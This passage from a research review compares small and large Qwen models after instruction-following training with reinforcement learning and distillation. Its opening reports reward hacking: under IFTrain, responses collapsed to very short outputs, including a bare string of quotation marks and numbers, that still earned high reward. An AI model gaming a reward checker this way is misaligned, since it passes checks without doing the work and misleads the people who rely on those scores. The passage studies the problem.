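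The responses provide stronger evidence of reward hacking. During training on IFTrain, the median response to a set of held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still received at least 80% of the maximum reward. One prompt contained a question about how many solutions an equation has and a requirement to use nested quotation marks. The model wrote a long string of quotation marks and rising numbers, which received the full reward. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed above 380 words, and no response with fewer than 30 words received at least 80% of the maximum reward.

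LIFT-Train's prompts call for whole documents, so longer responses are expected. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained on a version of LIFT-Train with short IFEval-style prompts, and again the responses didn't collapse. However, the IFTrain run only partly repeated the earlier method. It gave almost no reward unless a response met every constraint, and it didn't use the reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues recommended.

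LIFT-Train avoided the worst reward hacking, but it improved scores outside its own benchmark by only about a point. A model's LIFT-Bench score after this training is therefore no better a measure of its general ability than an IFEval score after training on IFEval's constraints.

### The same training at several sizes

A gap closes only if small models gain more than large ones. Three studies trained several sizes of Qwen model with the same method.

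In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used programs to check formal constraints and a trained classifier to check others, such as style. To train the classifier without human labels, they had the model answer a request both with and without a given constraint. They treated the response written with the constraint as satisfying it and the other as violating it.

Wang and colleagues tried to train models to check their own work. They found that Qwen3 models often restated the requirements in their reasoning without testing a draft against them. In one example, the third word of the fourth sentence had to be "light" or "lights". After training, the 32-billion-parameter model drafted a sentence beginning "Under the neon lights", counted the words, found that the third was "neon", and dropped "the" so that "lights" came third. The main reinforcement learning stage used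 only Chinese prompts, but scores on the English tests rose too.

In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on constraints that the models must work out from the prompt, for instance by doing a calculation or testing a condition. They first trained the models on worked examples of the reasoning, then used reinforcement learning.

The table shows how far the smaller model trailed the larger one, in percentage points, before and after both had the training. The first four rows come from Ren and colleagues, the next two from Wang and colleagues, and the last from Yang and colleagues.

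| Models | Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | IFEval | 38.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | Four less familiar tests | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B and 14B | IFEval | 32.6 | 24.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B and 14B | Four less familiar tests | 18.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | IFEval | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | IFBench | 9.6 | 18.2 |
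| Qwen3, 4B and 32B | Five outside tests | 9.2 | 11.8 |

The gap narrowed on IFEval in all three comparisons, partly because large models have little room to improve there. In Wang and colleagues' study, training cut failures by roughly half at both model sizes, and that alone shrank the gap in points. Ren and colleagues' results are a clearer case of a small model catching up. Training cut IFEval failures by 38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 15% for the 32B model.

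On the other tests, the small models didn't catch up overall. After training, the 1.7B Qwen3 model scored 39.3% on IFBench, slightly above the untrained 32B model's 38.4%, but training raised the 32B model's score to 57.5%. The measured gap between the two models widened. Each score has a margin of error of five to six points, so the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign that the gap narrowed. On CFBench, a test with more realistic requirements, the gap between the same two models went from 14 points to 13.

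Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more because they learn and reason better, and their results for each stage of training fit this explanation. The table shows the average gain, in points, across the eight scores they report on the five outside tests.

| Model | Worked examples only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
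| Qwen3-32B | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone helped little at any size, and least for the 4B model. Yang and colleagues think the untrained models rarely produce good reasoning on these prompts, which leaves little to reinforce. Worked examples help with this problem, but the larger models also gained more from them.

All three comparisons use Qwen models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what the same training would do for the largest models. The best training settings may also differ with model size.

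### Learning from larger models

A small model can also learn from a larger model's output, a method called distillation. Liquid AI used it when first training LFM2-2.6B. For the newer LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI trained specialized teacher models and distilled several skills from them before a final stage of reinforcement learning. In this kind of distillation, the small model writes its own responses and the teachers correct them. The company's scores don't separate the effect of distillation from the effects of the other stages.

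Wang and colleagues tested how much a small model needs help from stronger models. Before the main reinforcement learning stage, they trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on about 2,000 responses each. The first version's responses all came from an earlier trained copy of the same model, while some of the second's came from two much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao 1.6.

| Test | Own responses only | With stronger models' responses |
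|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| IFBench | 39.1% | 39.3% |
| CFBench | 72% | 72% |
| SuperCLUE (Chinese) | 23.2% | 29.9% |

The stronger models' responses made a clear difference only on SuperCLUE, which sets strict constraints in Chinese. On the other three tests, the small model did about as well by learning from its own successes.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on other models' responses. They collected responses from five models, three of them with at least 70 billion parameters, and paired those that met every constraint with ones that didn't. They then trained Tülu 3 8B to prefer the successful response in each pair. It scored 79.7% on IFEval and 29.3% on IFBench, compared with 89.7% and 30.6% after reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning's advantage was 10 points on the familiar constraints in IFEval but only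 about one point on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench.

The other models often failed on these prompts, which limited what the small model could learn from them. The prompts had up to five constraints, and the models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of their responses. They also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so there were few good responses to the hard prompts, where the small model most needed examples.
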